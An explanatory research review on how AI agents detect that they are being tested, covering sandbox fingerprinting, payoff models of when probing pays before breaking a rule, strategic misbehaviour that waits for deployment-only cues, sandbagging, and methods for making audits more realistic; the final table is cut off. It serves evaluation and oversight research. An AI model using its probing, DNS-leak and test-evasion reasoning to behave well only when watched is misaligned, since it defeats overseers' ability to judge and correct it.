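Faking a few of the signs would not have helped much. The researchers repeatedly removed whichever sign the classifier relied on most, and its accuracy stayed above 90% even without the top twenty. The signs also have to fit the machine's age. A second model estimated a computer's age from its wear, and sandboxes showed far too little wear for the age they reported.

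Accuracy may be lower than reported on sandboxes from operators that weren't in the training data. A single search engine's crawlers supplied 50 of the 98 sandbox machines, and the random split probably put some of them in the training data and others in the test data. But the differences in the table are so large that the main finding doesn't depend on the exact percentage.

Test environments for agents often lack wear for the same reason, since each run gets a new container. How much this reveals depends on what the test imitates. A hosted coding agent may well start in a fresh container in deployment too, so an empty recycle bin wouldn't suggest a test. But an agent supposedly working on an accountant's laptop would have good reason to suspect one if the browser had no history.

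### Missing AI software

The measurement study, published in July 2026, looked for a newer sign of ordinary use: traces that AI software would leave on a computer. It searched for these in the documentation and configuration files of 284 open-source AI projects. A group of 41 currently popular projects supplied 19 folders, 144 environment variables, 28 network ports and 264 Python packages, or 450 artefacts without duplicates. A larger group supplied 4,150 checks.

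The researchers turned these into small Windows programs that needed no administrator rights, and ran them in February 2026. The programs only tested whether a folder existed, a variable was set, a port answered or a package was installed. Many sandboxes block web connections, so the programs encoded their results in DNS lookups, and the results got out of all seven sandbox platforms. An operator who blocks an agent's web access but allows unrestricted DNS leaves the same route open.

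The twelve artefacts found only on the real computers included the configuration folders of the coding tools Claude Code and Cursor, a store of downloaded models, an OpenAI API key and the port used by Ollama, a program for running models locally. To confirm that such traces come from installing AI software, the researchers started with a clean computer and added tools and packages in 214 steps. The share of positive checks in the larger set rose from 0.6% to 17.8%, while the share for the old virtual-machine checks stayed between 5.1% and 5.5%. Most of the new traces were Python packages, many of them installed automatically because other packages required them.

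The researchers also faked the artefacts with empty folders, invented keys and open ports. This raised the share of positive checks to about 40%, but slightly more careful checks exposed four of the five fakes tested. One of these checks used about five lines of code to test whether a folder was empty. The fifth fake passed because it was actually a real folder left over from the installation experiment.

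The study concludes that faking an AI user's computer convincingly takes much more effort than detecting a fake. This is plausible, since real software needs regular updates, but the researchers did not measure how much work that upkeep takes. Their three real computers were all powerful and had the same high-end graphics card. These checks would classify an office computer without AI tools as a sandbox, and the study doesn't claim that any malware uses such checks.

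These artefacts may be less useful for recognising an agent test, because the agent's own harness can create some of them. Claude Code, for example, leaves its configuration folder wherever it runs. The broader difficulty remains that what people keep on their computers changes, so a test environment that looked convincing two years ago can become recognisable even if nobody has altered it.

### The same failure in agent tests

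In *Evasive Intelligence*, Aonzo and colleagues argue that agent evaluation can fail in the same way as malware analysis. They point out that test conditions become part of the input of any system that can observe them, malicious or not, and its behaviour may depend on them.

They call the ability to detect a test and act on it "evaluator-discrimination". They consider it plausible when an agent works over many steps, has tools to investigate its surroundings, and is trained or deployed in a way that makes it useful to appear safe. An agent's training, prompt, harness or a badly chosen reward could each make it behave differently when tested, even if it has no stable goal or intention to deceive.

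Aonzo and colleagues expect better monitoring of agents to encourage subtler evasion, because each improvement in sandboxes led to malware that checked for them in subtler ways. Malware analysts were also never able to treat an uneventful run as proof that a program was harmless.

The article argues by analogy and contains no experiments. Other work provides the evidence that agents can find out where they are and that some behave differently when they recognise a test. The malware literature adds some experience from many years of attempts to conceal an environment. How much of that experience applies to agents depends on how closely they resemble malware, and the two differ in several important ways.

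### Where agents differ from malware

Malware can run only the checks its author chose in advance, usually just one or two. An agent can invent a check in the middle of a task and interpret the result using what it already knows, as OpenClaw did when it connected a domain name with AISI's work. Aonzo and colleagues recognise this difference, noting that an agent may check whether its actions are real, where malware would check whether it is in a virtual machine. Hiding the virtual machine would not stop an agent from noticing that a customer's emails read like a script.

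Recognizing a test by understanding it is also less reliable than running a fixed check. A good red pill for QEMU gives the same answer every time, while an agent's conclusion can vary from run to run and can be wrong, as when Gemini models doubted the true date. Malware analysts can also often find the instruction that performs a check and change it. An agent has no such instruction, and although researchers can alter a model's internal activity to suppress its awareness of a test, this is much less precise.

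Agents, unlike malware, are also not necessarily hostile. Criminals write malware to make money and revise it when analysts catch it, so its checks for a test environment keep improving. An agent fixing a bug has no obvious reason to time processor instructions. Modest concealment may therefore work better on most agents than on malware, if the task gives them no reason to investigate. This advantage may not last if training rewards models for working out how a test is scored.

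It is also harder to predict which way a test will err when there is no hostile author. Malware hides harmful behaviour, so analysts know a sandbox is likely to make a program look too safe. Aonzo and colleagues expect the same bias in agent tests, but the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study looked less careful in the evaluation than in production.

Evaluators' biggest advantage over malware analysts is control over deployment. Analysts can't make the world's computers look like a sandbox, but a company that hosts its own agents can run tests and real work from the same container image, with the same kind of hostname and the same network rules. Those details then no longer help an agent tell a test from real work, even if they are obviously artificial. The spread of virtual machines had a similar, unintended effect on malware, because running in one stopped being a reliable sign of analysis.

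That control has limits. A developer whose agent runs on customers' laptops can't make those laptops uniform, and anybody can run an open-weight model on any machine. An outside evaluator such as AISI may not know exactly what a company's deployment environment looks like, let alone be able to change it. Even a company that controls both the test and deployment environments can standardise only the machine, because its customers supply the files and requests the agent sees in real work.

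## When does it pay an agent to probe its environment?

An agent that could tell tests from real work by probing its environment has reason to probe only if the answer would change what it does. A small model with invented numbers shows when the answer would matter and what hiding the difference would then achieve.

### The choice without a probe

Suppose a coding agent finds an administrator's password that its instructions forbid it to use. Using it would let the agent finish the job sooner. In deployment nobody notices, and the agent gains 1. In a test the tester always notices, and the agent loses 19, perhaps because the developer retrains or withdraws it. If the agent doesn't use the password, it gets 0 in both settings.

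If the agent puts the probability that it is in a test at *q*, breaking the rule gives it (1 − *q*) − 19*q*, or 1 − 20*q*, on average. That is positive only when *q* is below 5%, so the agent breaks the rule only then.

Suppose the agent knows *p*, the share of such situations that are tests. If *p* is 10%, an agent with no other information complies everywhere. If *p* is 2%, it violates the rules everywhere, and the tester catches it in every test.

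### What a probe is worth

Suppose the agent can now run a command without penalty before it decides. It lists the running programs and looks for a monitoring tool, which is present in 90% of tests and 10% of deployments. We call the tool's presence a flag.

If *p* is 10%, then 100 of every 1,000 situations are tests and 900 are deployments. A flag appears in 90 of the tests and 90 of the deployments, so an agent that sees one has an even chance of being in a test, and it complies. No flag appears in the other 10 tests and 810 deployments, so an agent that sees none has only a 1.2% chance of being in a test, and it breaks the rule. It gains 810 in those deployments and loses 190 in those tests, for a net gain of 620, or 0.62 per situation. Without the probe it would have complied every time and gained nothing, so the probe is worth 0.62 per situation.

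Suppose the operator hides the tool in some of the tests, so that the flag appears in only 60% of them. Then 40 tests show no flag, and when the agent sees no flag, the chance that it is in a test rises to 4.7%, just under its limit. It still violates, but its net gain is only 810 − 760 = 50, and the probe is worth 0.05. If the flag appears in fewer than about 57% of tests, the losses from violating exceed the gains, so the agent complies whether or not it sees the flag, and the probe is worth nothing.

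When *p* is 2%, 20 of every 1,000 situations are tests and 980 are deployments. An agent that doesn't probe violates in all of them and gets 980 − 380 = 600, or 0.60 per situation. A probe can show this agent when to hold back. If it flags 90% of tests, the agent holds back in 18 of them and avoids losing 342, but false alarms make it give up 98 gains in deployment. The probe therefore adds 244, or 0.24 per situation. At the same false-alarm rate, it helps only if it flags more than about 26% of tests, or just over 5 of the 20.

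The table gives the agent's behaviour in each case. The probe flags 10% of deployments throughout.

| Share of situations that are tests | Tests flagged | Value of the probe | Violations in tests | Violations in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 0.62 | 10% | 90% |
| 10% | 60% | 0.05 | 40% | 90% |
| 10% | 50% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 90% | 0.24 | 10% | 90% |
| 2% | 60% | 0.13 | 40% | 90% |
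| 2% | 20% | 0 | 100% | 100% |

### Deterrence and detection

An operator might hide from an agent whether it is in a test or in deployment for two purposes. The first is deterrence, in which the agent complies in deployment because it might be in a test. The second is detection, in which the agent breaks the rule in a test because it thinks it is in deployment, and the tester learns how it would behave there.

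When 10% of situations are tests, cutting the flag rate from 90% to 60% does not improve deterrence, since the agent still violates in 90% of deployments. But it raises the chance of seeing at least one violation in ten tests with independent results from 65% to over 99%. Cutting the rate further, to 50%, stops violations in both deployment and tests. The tester then sees no violations and cannot tell whether the agent is trustworthy or merely deterred, which matters if the agent later finds convincing evidence that nobody is testing it.

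When only 2% of runs are tests, no amount of hiding deters the agent. Hiding makes it violate more often in tests, which is useful only if the operator acts on those violations. Very thorough hiding makes deployment slightly worse, because the agent no longer mistakes deployment for a test, a mistake that had made it comply 10% of the time.

A disguise that serves one of these aims can therefore fail at the other. An operator who wants to know what an agent would do benefits from tests that are rare or realistic enough that the agent risks misbehaving, while one who mainly wants good behaviour in deployment would prefer the agent to always suspect a test.

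### When probing has a price

A loss of *c* from probing reduces the value of the probe by the same amount. If *c* is 0.2 and 10% of situations are tests, the agent probes only if the flag appears in more than about 68% of tests, compared with 57% when *c* is 0. If 2% of situations are tests, the threshold rises from 26% to about 78%. An agent that stops probing acts on its starting suspicion, so it goes back to complying if 10% of situations are tests and to violating everywhere if 2% are.

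Probing most channels in a sandbox takes an agent almost no effort. Substantial effort is more likely when a probe needs many steps, such as timing a thousand requests or comparing a company's records with the public web.

An agent that probes also risks being noticed. Suppose testers read the test records and notice a share *n* of the probes, and the agent loses 19 for each one they notice, on top of any penalty for breaking the rule. When tests make up 10% of cases, the expected loss from a probe is 1.9*n*, so the 90% probe stops being worthwhile once testers notice about a third of the probes. If hiding has already cut the flag rate to 60%, noticing fewer than 3% is enough. When tests make up only 2% of cases, the agent is rarely in a test when it probes, so testers would have to notice about 64% of the probes to deter it from using the 90% probe.

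Aonzo and colleagues suggest limiting how fast an agent can query its environment, which would make probing less worthwhile. Penalties for suspicious commands are harder to target at probing alone. If ordinary work also triggers them, an agent can avoid them only by doing that work less well.

### Restrictions that reveal a test

A cue's strength is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the cue in one setting divided by the probability of seeing it in the other. An agent can update a suspicion by writing it as odds, so that 10% becomes 1 to 9, and multiplying the odds by this ratio.

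An agent can learn from a query even when it is refused. Suppose an operator blocks a query about the cloud provider in 80% of tests, to stop the agent from learning that it is on a rented test machine, and ordinary security settings block the same query in 20% of deployments. A refusal is then four times as likely in a test. If the agent initially assigns a 10% probability to being in a test, a refusal moves the odds from 1:9 to 4:9 and raises that probability to 31%, even though the agent never learns the provider's name.

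An answered query is worse for the operator. An answer is four times as likely in deployment as in a test, so it moves the odds of a test to 1:36, or a probability of 2.7%, which is low enough for the agent to violate. The restriction therefore makes probing worth 0.34 to the agent, because per thousand situations it gains in the 720 deployments where it gets an answer and loses in only 20 tests. If the provider's name had been a weak clue, like the 60% flag worth 0.05, the operator would have done better to leave it visible.

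If the query were blocked equally often in both settings, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and the agent would learn nothing from either a refusal or an answer. Likelihood ratios also explain the break-even points above. To lower an agent's suspicion from 10% to below 5%, an observation must be at least 19/9, or about 2.1, times as likely in deployment as in a test. The absence of a flag meets that threshold only if the flag appears in at least 57% of tests.

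### A limit on what any probe can reveal

An operator can calculate an upper limit on how well any probe could distinguish tests from deployment, even though it can't list every probe an agent might invent. The limit is the total variation distance between what an agent sees in tests and what it sees in deployment. This distance is half the sum, over all possible observations, of the absolute difference between an observation's probabilities in the two settings. It is 0 if the settings look identical and 1 if they have no observation in common.

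Suppose an agent checks the kernel's version string:

| Version string | In tests | In deployment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends in `aws` | 60% | 20% | +40 points |
| Standard Linux version | 30% | 50% | −20 points |
| Anything else | 10% | 30% | −20 points |

Half of 40 + 20 + 20 is 40 points, so the total variation distance is 0.40. Any probe based on this string flags some of the rows. Its true-positive rate *t* is the share of tests it flags, its false-positive rate *f* is the share of deployments it flags, and *t* − *f* is the sum of the differences in the flagged rows. That sum is largest when the probe flags exactly the rows with a positive difference. Here the only such row is `aws`, which gives 60% − 20%, or 40 points. Each column adds up to 100%, so the positive and negative differences cancel, and the positive ones always add up to half the total absolute difference, which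 is the distance. No such probe can therefore have a *t* − *f* greater than the distance. Flagging a row only some of the time doesn't help, since it counts only part of that row's difference.

The limit covers everything an agent might do only if an observation means the agent's whole record, including the output of every command it could choose to run. Small differences between tests and deployments add up over that record. A clue that appears in 60% of tests and 40% of deployments gives a distance of only 0.20, but ten independent clues like it give a combined distance of 0.47.

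The limit applies to the difference between the two rates, and probes with the same difference can have very different values. With 10% tests, the value of a free probe that the agent acts on is 0.9(*t* − *f*) − (1 − *t*). A probe that flags 60% of tests and 10% of deployments is worth 0.05, while one that flags all tests and 50% of deployments is worth 0.45, though both have a difference of 50 points. When the second probe raises no flag, the agent knows it is in deployment. Probing can therefore be worthwhile even when the distance is small, but its value is at most 0.9 times the distance, so a modest penalty for probing can outweigh it.

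A related result in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) limits the gap between an agent's expected harm in tests and in deployment to *B*√(2*I*). *B* is the greatest possible harm, and *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much the agent's observations reduce uncertainty about which setting it is in. By this formula, a leak of one hundredth of a bit would allow a gap of up to 12% of *B*. This is a worst case, so the actual gap may be smaller. The inequality behind the formula holds as written when tests and deployments are equally common, and the proof also assumes that the same action is equally harmful in both. Santos-Grueiro notes that mutual information is generally impractical to calculate for long interactions, so operators can't simply measure it to find out how safe they are.

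### Leaky deception and inspection

Game theorists have long studied similar problems. In a signalling game, a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't, and the receiver acts on the sender's message. In the standard version, the receiver cannot detect a lie. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that sometimes raises an alarm when the message is false.

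Their example is a honeypot, here a decoy computer that a network's defender sets up to attract and study attackers. The defender can make a honeypot look busy or a real system look idle. The attacker sees how active the machine is, may notice signs that it is fake, and then attacks or withdraws. The attacker is in much the same position as an agent that might be in a test.

In the worked case, the alarm goes off 90% of the time when the defender is deceiving the attacker and 30% otherwise. Pawlick and colleagues measure the detector's quality by the difference, 0.6, which is the quantity that total variation distance limits. Whether or not the alarm goes off, the attacker attacks if fewer than 19% of machines are honeypots and withdraws if more than 67% are. The alarm affects its choice only between those two thresholds, just as a probe is useful to an agent only if the result could change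 what it does.

In that middle range, both sides do best by being unpredictable. When 28% of machines are honeypots, the defender disguises only about half of them as busy. When a busy machine sets off the alarm, the attacker withdraws about 83% of the time.

The defender can be better off when the attacker has a more accurate detector. If 10% of machines are honeypots, an attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks every machine. An attacker with a good detector acts on its alarms, and false alarms keep the attacker away from some real systems. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders should not always try to eliminate leaks. The result depends on the defender caring far more about protecting real systems than about luring attackers into honeypots. A tester who mainly wanted detection would have different priorities, but the same effect occurs in the model above when 2% of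 cases are tests, because false alarms restrain the agent in deployment.

Inspection games address how often to check. As Pawlick and colleagues describe them, an inspector designs an inspection to motivate someone to follow a rule, chooses how likely it is to happen, and uses the result to decide whether to trust them. In the model above, making 5% of situations tests is enough to deter an agent that cannot probe. Deterring an agent with the 90% probe requires 32%. If the tests are hidden well enough that the probe flags only 60% of them, the requirement falls to about 11%. Better hiding and more frequent testing can therefore partly replace each other. Aonzo and colleagues recommend unpredictable audits after release, which would lead an agent to expect a larger share of situations to be tests, provided it knows about the audits.

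### When the agent chooses what to learn

*Game-Theoretic Analysis of Cyber Deception* (2019) presents the same leaky-deception model and states its main simplification, which is that neither player controls how likely the evidence is to appear. This assumption fits a liar who gives himself away by accident, but not a sandbox, where the operator decides what to hide and the agent decides where to look.

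An analysis that fixes the agent's information in advance can overstate the benefit of hiding some of it. In the earlier example with 10% tests, suppose the operator completely removes the monitoring tool from the process list. If that list were the agent's only source of information, the agent would now comply everywhere. But suppose it can also read a server's certificate, which flags 85% of tests and 15% of deployments, and that doing so lowers its payoff by 0.02. Reading the certificate is then worth a net 0.46 to the agent. Hiding the tool has lowered the agent's payoff by only 0.16, and the agent still violates in 85% of deployments. OpenClaw similarly switched sources when AISI hid its internal addresses.

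A model that simply gives the agent the probe's result can also overestimate violations. If running the 60% probe lowers the agent's payoff by 0.10, the agent won't run it and will comply, but the model would predict violations in 90% of deployments.

In economists' models of costly information acquisition, a decision-maker chooses how much information to gather and keeps looking only while the expected improvement in its decision justifies the search. The operator therefore needs to ask which probe the agent would try next and how much that probe would reveal.

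The agent's reasons for probing also depend on how the operator uses evaluation results. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) analyses an agent that knows its own ability and chooses how well to perform on an evaluation, when a high score makes deployment less likely. The agent sandbags more if it values deployment more or if the operator relies more on the score. The paper concludes that judging the value of a more informative test generally requires considering how the test might change the agent's hidden behaviour.

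An agent can likewise have more reason to probe when the operator relies more on its tests. With 2% tests, suppose an operator trusts its improved sandbox so much that the agent now loses 40 instead of 19 if it fails a test. The agent would still violate without a probe, but the 90% probe is now worth 0.62 to it instead of 0.24.

### Agents that forget earlier tests

The model so far treats each situation separately. In practice, an operator runs many tests before deciding whether to deploy. In *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) study an agent that cannot remember earlier tests or tell a test from deployment. Game theorists call such forgetting imperfect recall. The assumption would be strange for a person but is plausible for an AI agent, because an operator can start every run from the same saved state.

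In this model, the operator can decline to deploy the agent but cannot punish it. A misaligned agent gains *R* if it misbehaves in deployment, loses 1 if it behaves well there, and gets 0 if it is never deployed. Suppose the operator deploys the agent only if it behaves well in all *N* tests. The agent then gets 0 if it always misbehaves, because it is never deployed, and loses 1 if it always behaves well. Its best strategy is to behave well at random, with probability *N*/(*N* + 1) × *R*/(*R* + 1) each time.

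If *R* is 9 and there are five tests, the agent behaves 75% of the time and has a 24% chance of passing all five. With twenty tests, it behaves 86% of the time, but its chance of passing them all falls below 5%. Chen and colleagues call this the screening effect, which corresponds to detection. An agent that passes all twenty still behaves 86% of the time in deployment, which they call the disciplining effect and which corresponds to deterrence.

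Chen and colleagues prove that screening an agent with enough tests will almost certainly catch it if it is misaligned, even if it sees noisy clues about whether it is being tested. This holds if every clue it might see also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability. A misaligned agent must be willing to misbehave after at least one of the clues, since deployment would otherwise have negative value for it, and that clue will eventually appear in a test.

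*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when the condition fails. If some observations occur only in deployment, and the agent expects to see one there, it can behave well until it does, and no number of tests will catch it. This is why the probe that flagged every test and half of deployments was so much more useful to the agent than the other probe with the same 50-point difference. If the unmistakable signs occur only in tests, the agent may risk misbehaving when it sees none, and further tests can catch it. For an operator who wants to detect misbehaviour, features of deployment that tests lack are therefore a bigger problem than giveaways in some of the tests.

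Kovařík and colleagues also give an example of how far assuming that behaviour is fixed can mislead. A company runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant that has a 50% chance of being misaligned, and plans to use it 10,000 times. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code at a fixed rate of 1%, passing every test would cut the chance of misalignment to less than 1 in 20,000. But a strategic assistant that cannot recognise the tests, and gains nothing from complying, would misbehave about once in 1,000 jobs. It would have about a 37% chance of passing every test, and would then introduce an average of ten vulnerabilities in use. These figures imply, by Bayes' rule, that an assistant that passed would still have a 27% chance of being misaligned.

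These results depend heavily on the agent forgetting its earlier tests. An agent that remembers them can count them and knows it is in deployment after the last possible one. Running a random number of tests can still leave such an agent unsure whether it is being tested, but Chen and colleagues show that this works only if the operator can commit to the testing plan in advance. An agent that keeps notes between runs, or finds logs of earlier ones, may regain some of the memory that the operator meant to remove.

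Working out the best strategy for a forgetful agent is also hard in general. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of such problems, including some in which an agent must pass simulated tests before deployment. A commercial solver that looks for the exact optimum failed on all but tiny cases. Other methods found good strategies in much larger cases, but without a guarantee that they were the best. A real agent may not come close to the calculated optimum.

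### What the payoffs leave out

The loss of 19 assumes that the agent has that much to lose. If the only penalty for failing a test is losing deployment, the loss cannot exceed what deployment is worth to the agent. An agent that wants deployment solely to break rules gains nothing from a deployment in which it always complies. Permanent deterrence therefore requires the agent to value something else about deployment or to fear another consequence of failing, such as retraining. Chen and colleagues find that an operator can perfectly discipline a misaligned agent that prefers behaving well in deployment to not being deployed, but their main model assumes the opposite preference.

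Some violations also offer larger gains than others. An agent that stands to gain *g* from a violation takes the risk when the chance of a test is below *g*/(*g* + 19), which is 5% for a gain of 1 and 34% for a gain of 10. A test rate that prevents minor violations could therefore fail to deter the most tempting ones, and an agent might behave well for months while it waits for a large enough opportunity.

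The model also assumes that testing catches every violation and that nobody catches any in deployment. Kovařík and colleagues consider an agent with a third option, which serves its own aims but looks like compliance to the evaluator. A misaligned agent in their model always prefers this option to real compliance, so even a perfectly disguised test would miss it. Monitoring in deployment, by contrast, gives the agent a reason to comply even when it is sure it is not being tested.

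Finally, the agent in the model knows exactly what counts as a violation and changes its behaviour only when it benefits. Real agents can misjudge a test's purpose, as OpenAI's experiments showed. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) separates strategic dependence on signs of a test from incidental dependence, where a model behaves differently because it has overfitted to features that tests happen to share. Removing those features would affect an incidental response, but probing costs and penalties would not, because the agent isn't weighing them.

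## How much harder do changes to the environment make it to recognise a test?

Researchers have made test environments more realistic and measured how much harder this makes it for models to recognise that they are being tested. The effect ranges from large to barely detectable, depending on the model and the task. Nearly all of these studies changed prompts, tools, code and simulated people, not hostnames, cloud metadata or clocks.

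### Measuring recognition

The simplest measure is verbalized evaluation awareness. A judge model reads an agent's reasoning and output and counts the runs in which the agent mentions that it may be in a test. The count is a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and it depends on how much reasoning the tester can see. In AISI's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never did, but the institute had no access to its reasoning.

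Testers also have to decide which remarks count as recognising a test. AISI counted any mention of a possible test, although the models often went on to treat the scenario as real. The judge in *Propensity Inference* (2026) ignores facts supplied by the agent's prompt, such as a statement that it is running in a sandbox.

A tester can instead ask the model after the run whether it was in a test. Ordinary users almost never ask this, so the question is itself a hint. The answer also depends on the wording. *Do models know when they are being evaluated?* (2025) compared 162 ways of asking and found that wordings that worked well for one model often worked less well for another. One reader tried two of them on Anthropic's internal coding traffic. With the first wording, Claude Sonnet 4 consistently labelled 94 of 100 random prompts as real. The second wording produced many more false alarms,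 even on obviously ordinary work.

A modest improvement in an environment may not show up even when a model rates realism on a numerical scale. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026), Sonnet 4.5 rated transcripts from 0 (certainly a test) to 10 (certainly real). Its ratings clustered around a few values, and it sometimes confidently rated real coding sessions as tests.

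Kissane and colleagues preferred a metric called the realism win rate. A judge model compares two transcripts, one from a test and one from deployment, and picks the more realistic one. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the test. At 0% the judge always identifies the test, and at 50% it does no better than guessing.

Ahlqvist and colleagues regard this kind of measure as closer to an upper bound on awareness. The judge knows that one of the transcripts is a test and can compare the two, which an agent in the middle of a task cannot do. A win rate of 5% therefore doesn't mean an agent would recognise 95% of tests as they happened. The two bounds can be far apart. GPT-5.5 hardly ever mentioned being tested in ordinary audits, though its transcripts don't always show its reasoning. When asked to compare transcripts, it picked out the audit about 99% of the time.

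The realism win rate also depends heavily on the choice of deployment transcripts. Kissane and colleagues first used 25 of the lead author's own coding sessions. These involved lower stakes than most safety tests, so a judge could identify the test just by choosing the more alarming transcript. They therefore added a second set that included harmful requests and unusual personal situations from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. When the judge compared real transcripts with one another, it tended to rate the harmful ones as less realistic. A test of harmful behaviour may therefore score well below 50% even if its environment is flawless.

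### Real prompts, tools and code

Much of the research uses Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for automated audits. An auditor model receives a short scenario description, called a seed, and simulates everything around the target, the model under test. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, defines its tools, plays the user and makes up the result of every command, so the target's commands never run on a real computer.

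Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases to copy or adapt. Five programming scenarios tested for reward hacking, or cheating to get a good result. In one, the user asked the target to fix a real bug in software that writes HTML tables. The user told the target not to change the tests, but one test was impossible to pass without cheating. Sonnet 4.5 acted as auditor, target and judge, and the researchers ran ten audits of each scenario.

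The real materials raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% to 32.8%. The average audit had looked more realistic than about one of the 25 real sessions, and this rose to about eight. Real system prompts and tools helped substantially even without the codebases. Codebases less relevant to the scenario worked only slightly less well.

For one scenario, the researchers also examined the judge's reasons for picking out the test. With the real materials, the judge cited a "too clean" transcript much less often, and unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated project to keep track of. A test that runs commands on a real machine would avoid that problem, since the files would actually be stored there.

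The target's rate of cheating did not change significantly. Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for cheating, cheated slightly more in the realistic audits, but the uncertainty was large. Recognition may not affect this kind of cheating much, or the audits may still have been too easy to recognise. Kissane and colleagues suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain which setting it is in.

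### When the task gives the test away

The same library barely improved the realism of a test of whether a model resists being shut down. The target works through small coding tasks until it receives an alert that a script will terminate it and replace it with a newer model. The target has permission to edit the script. Even with the real materials, the realism win rate stayed near 0%. Rewriting the seed to be more detailed and realistic, with the target building part of a machine-learning project, raised the rate to 15.0%. Adding the real materials to this version raised it only to 19.3%.

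AISI's case study distinguishes two sources of awareness that help to explain this. Awareness can be environment-driven, coming from the target's surroundings (including tool results and the simulated user's messages), or task-driven, coming from the task itself. A tester can separate the two by giving the target the same task in both settings, so that only the environment differs.

AISI simulated coding sessions based on logs of its own staff using Claude Code. A model summarised the task in each real session, and AISI ran those tasks through an improved version of Petri. AISI had improved Petri by inspecting the requests that Claude Code sends to Anthropic, then imitating Claude Code's tools and the way it manages long conversations. When models compared the simulated sessions with the real ones, most did worse than chance at picking out the test. The best model was right 62% of the time,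 which corresponds to a realism win rate of 38%.

AISI then used the same software for scenarios that gave the target a chance to sabotage safety research. Sonnet 4.5 rated these less test-like than the versions made with the original Petri 74% of the time, but every model still identified them as tests more than half the time when comparing them with real sessions. The models often cited the scenarios' high stakes, which disguising the machine better would not hide.

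Ivanov and Kadochnikov (2025) found the same limit earlier, in *It's hard to make scheming evals look realistic for LLMs*. They tried to disguise scenarios from Apollo Research's scheming benchmark, in which an agent discovers that its company's goals conflict with its own and that it can switch off the company's monitoring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the probability that these were tests at 0.90 to 0.98. The researchers gave Claude's reasons to a model that rewrote the scenarios. After three to five rewrites, the probability had not fallen and the scenarios barely worked as tests.

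Ivanov and Kadochnikov then made the scenarios longer, added a second change of goal, softened the dilemma and introduced informal language and typos. Together, these changes lowered the probability only to between 0.80 and 0.90. The researchers' own real prompts mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.35.

The reasons Claude gave for suspecting a test show why the rewrites achieved so little. It mentioned contradictory instructions in 97% of cases and threats against the AI in 89%, compared with 43% for suspicious technical details and file paths. When the researchers let the editor remove the conflict between goals, which the benchmark was designed to study, Claude stopped regarding the scenario as a test.

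One reader pointed out that the small fall in probability may understate the progress. In that reader's experiments, recent Claude models put the probability of a test at 0.7 to 0.9 until an environment became realistic enough, and then their estimates dropped abruptly to between 0.1 and 0.3. A change that lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.83 could therefore bring a scenario much closer to that point.

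### Revising every step of the audit

Ahlqvist and colleagues developed a method called critique refinement, which improves an audit one action at a time. An action might be a message from the simulated user or the output of a command. The process works as follows:

1. The auditor drafts its next action.
2. A copy of the target model explains what makes the draft look like part of a test.
3. The auditor revises the draft.
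4. Another copy of the target compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like deployment.

In the main experiment, the auditor wrote four drafts of every action and put each through two rounds of revision. Pairwise comparisons then eliminated three of the four, and the audit continued with the remaining one. The target never saw the criticism or the rejected drafts.

Repeatedly criticising and revising one draft worked much better than choosing from more drafts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the target, sixteen rounds of criticism raised the realism win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing among up to eight unrevised drafts barely changed it. Each round can remove a particular flaw, but a new draft may well repeat the flaws of earlier ones.

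Critique refinement takes a lot of compute. With four drafts, it uses about as much as letting the auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tested these longer audits, allowing the auditor to go back and try different approaches. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic of these audits reached a win rate of 18%, against 28% for critique refinement. The longer audits were better at provoking misconduct, so they may suit a tester who doesn't expect the target to behave differently in a test.

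More realistic audits also tend to drift from their purpose. A judge scored how closely each audit followed its seed, from 0 to 1. Under critique refinement, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 for GPT-5.5 and fell less for the other targets. If an audit is meant to give the target a chance to steal data, leaving out the data makes the audit more believable, but it then no longer tests for theft.

Ahlqvist and colleagues traced most of GPT-5.5's larger drop to the criticism it gave. Its comments referred to the specific goal of the audit about 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. On ten seeds with large drops, the score recovered when Opus 4.8 wrote the criticism, but not when it replaced GPT-5.5 in either of its other roles. The gains in realism persisted on seeds where the audit stayed close to its purpose, so they don't depend entirely on drift.

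Refinement also changes what the model is tempted to do, which makes its behaviour in ordinary and refined audits harder to compare. In the ordinary audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour consisted of drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing when it had nobody else to contact. The refined audits put less pressure on it and gave it somebody to contact, so it raised the problem internally. Its lower score for concerning behaviour therefore doesn't show that it had previously been reacting to signs of a test.

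Another possible weakness of critique refinement is that copies of the target help write its test, so a model trying to pass could steer the audit towards something harmless. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this in the models' reasoning, but did not investigate further.

### Running the target in a real harness

Ahlqvist and colleagues' other method, DISH, runs the target in the harness it would use in deployment. Claude models run in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 in Codex CLI and Gemini in Gemini CLI. The system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are therefore those of the real product. The auditor can still control the scenario because DISH intercepts the messages between the harness and the model.

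The table gives the realism win rates for both methods. Critique refinement used 149 seeds of many kinds, while DISH used 12 coding seeds and a rephrased version of each, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Target model | Critique refinement | DISH |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% to 26% | 9% to 21% |
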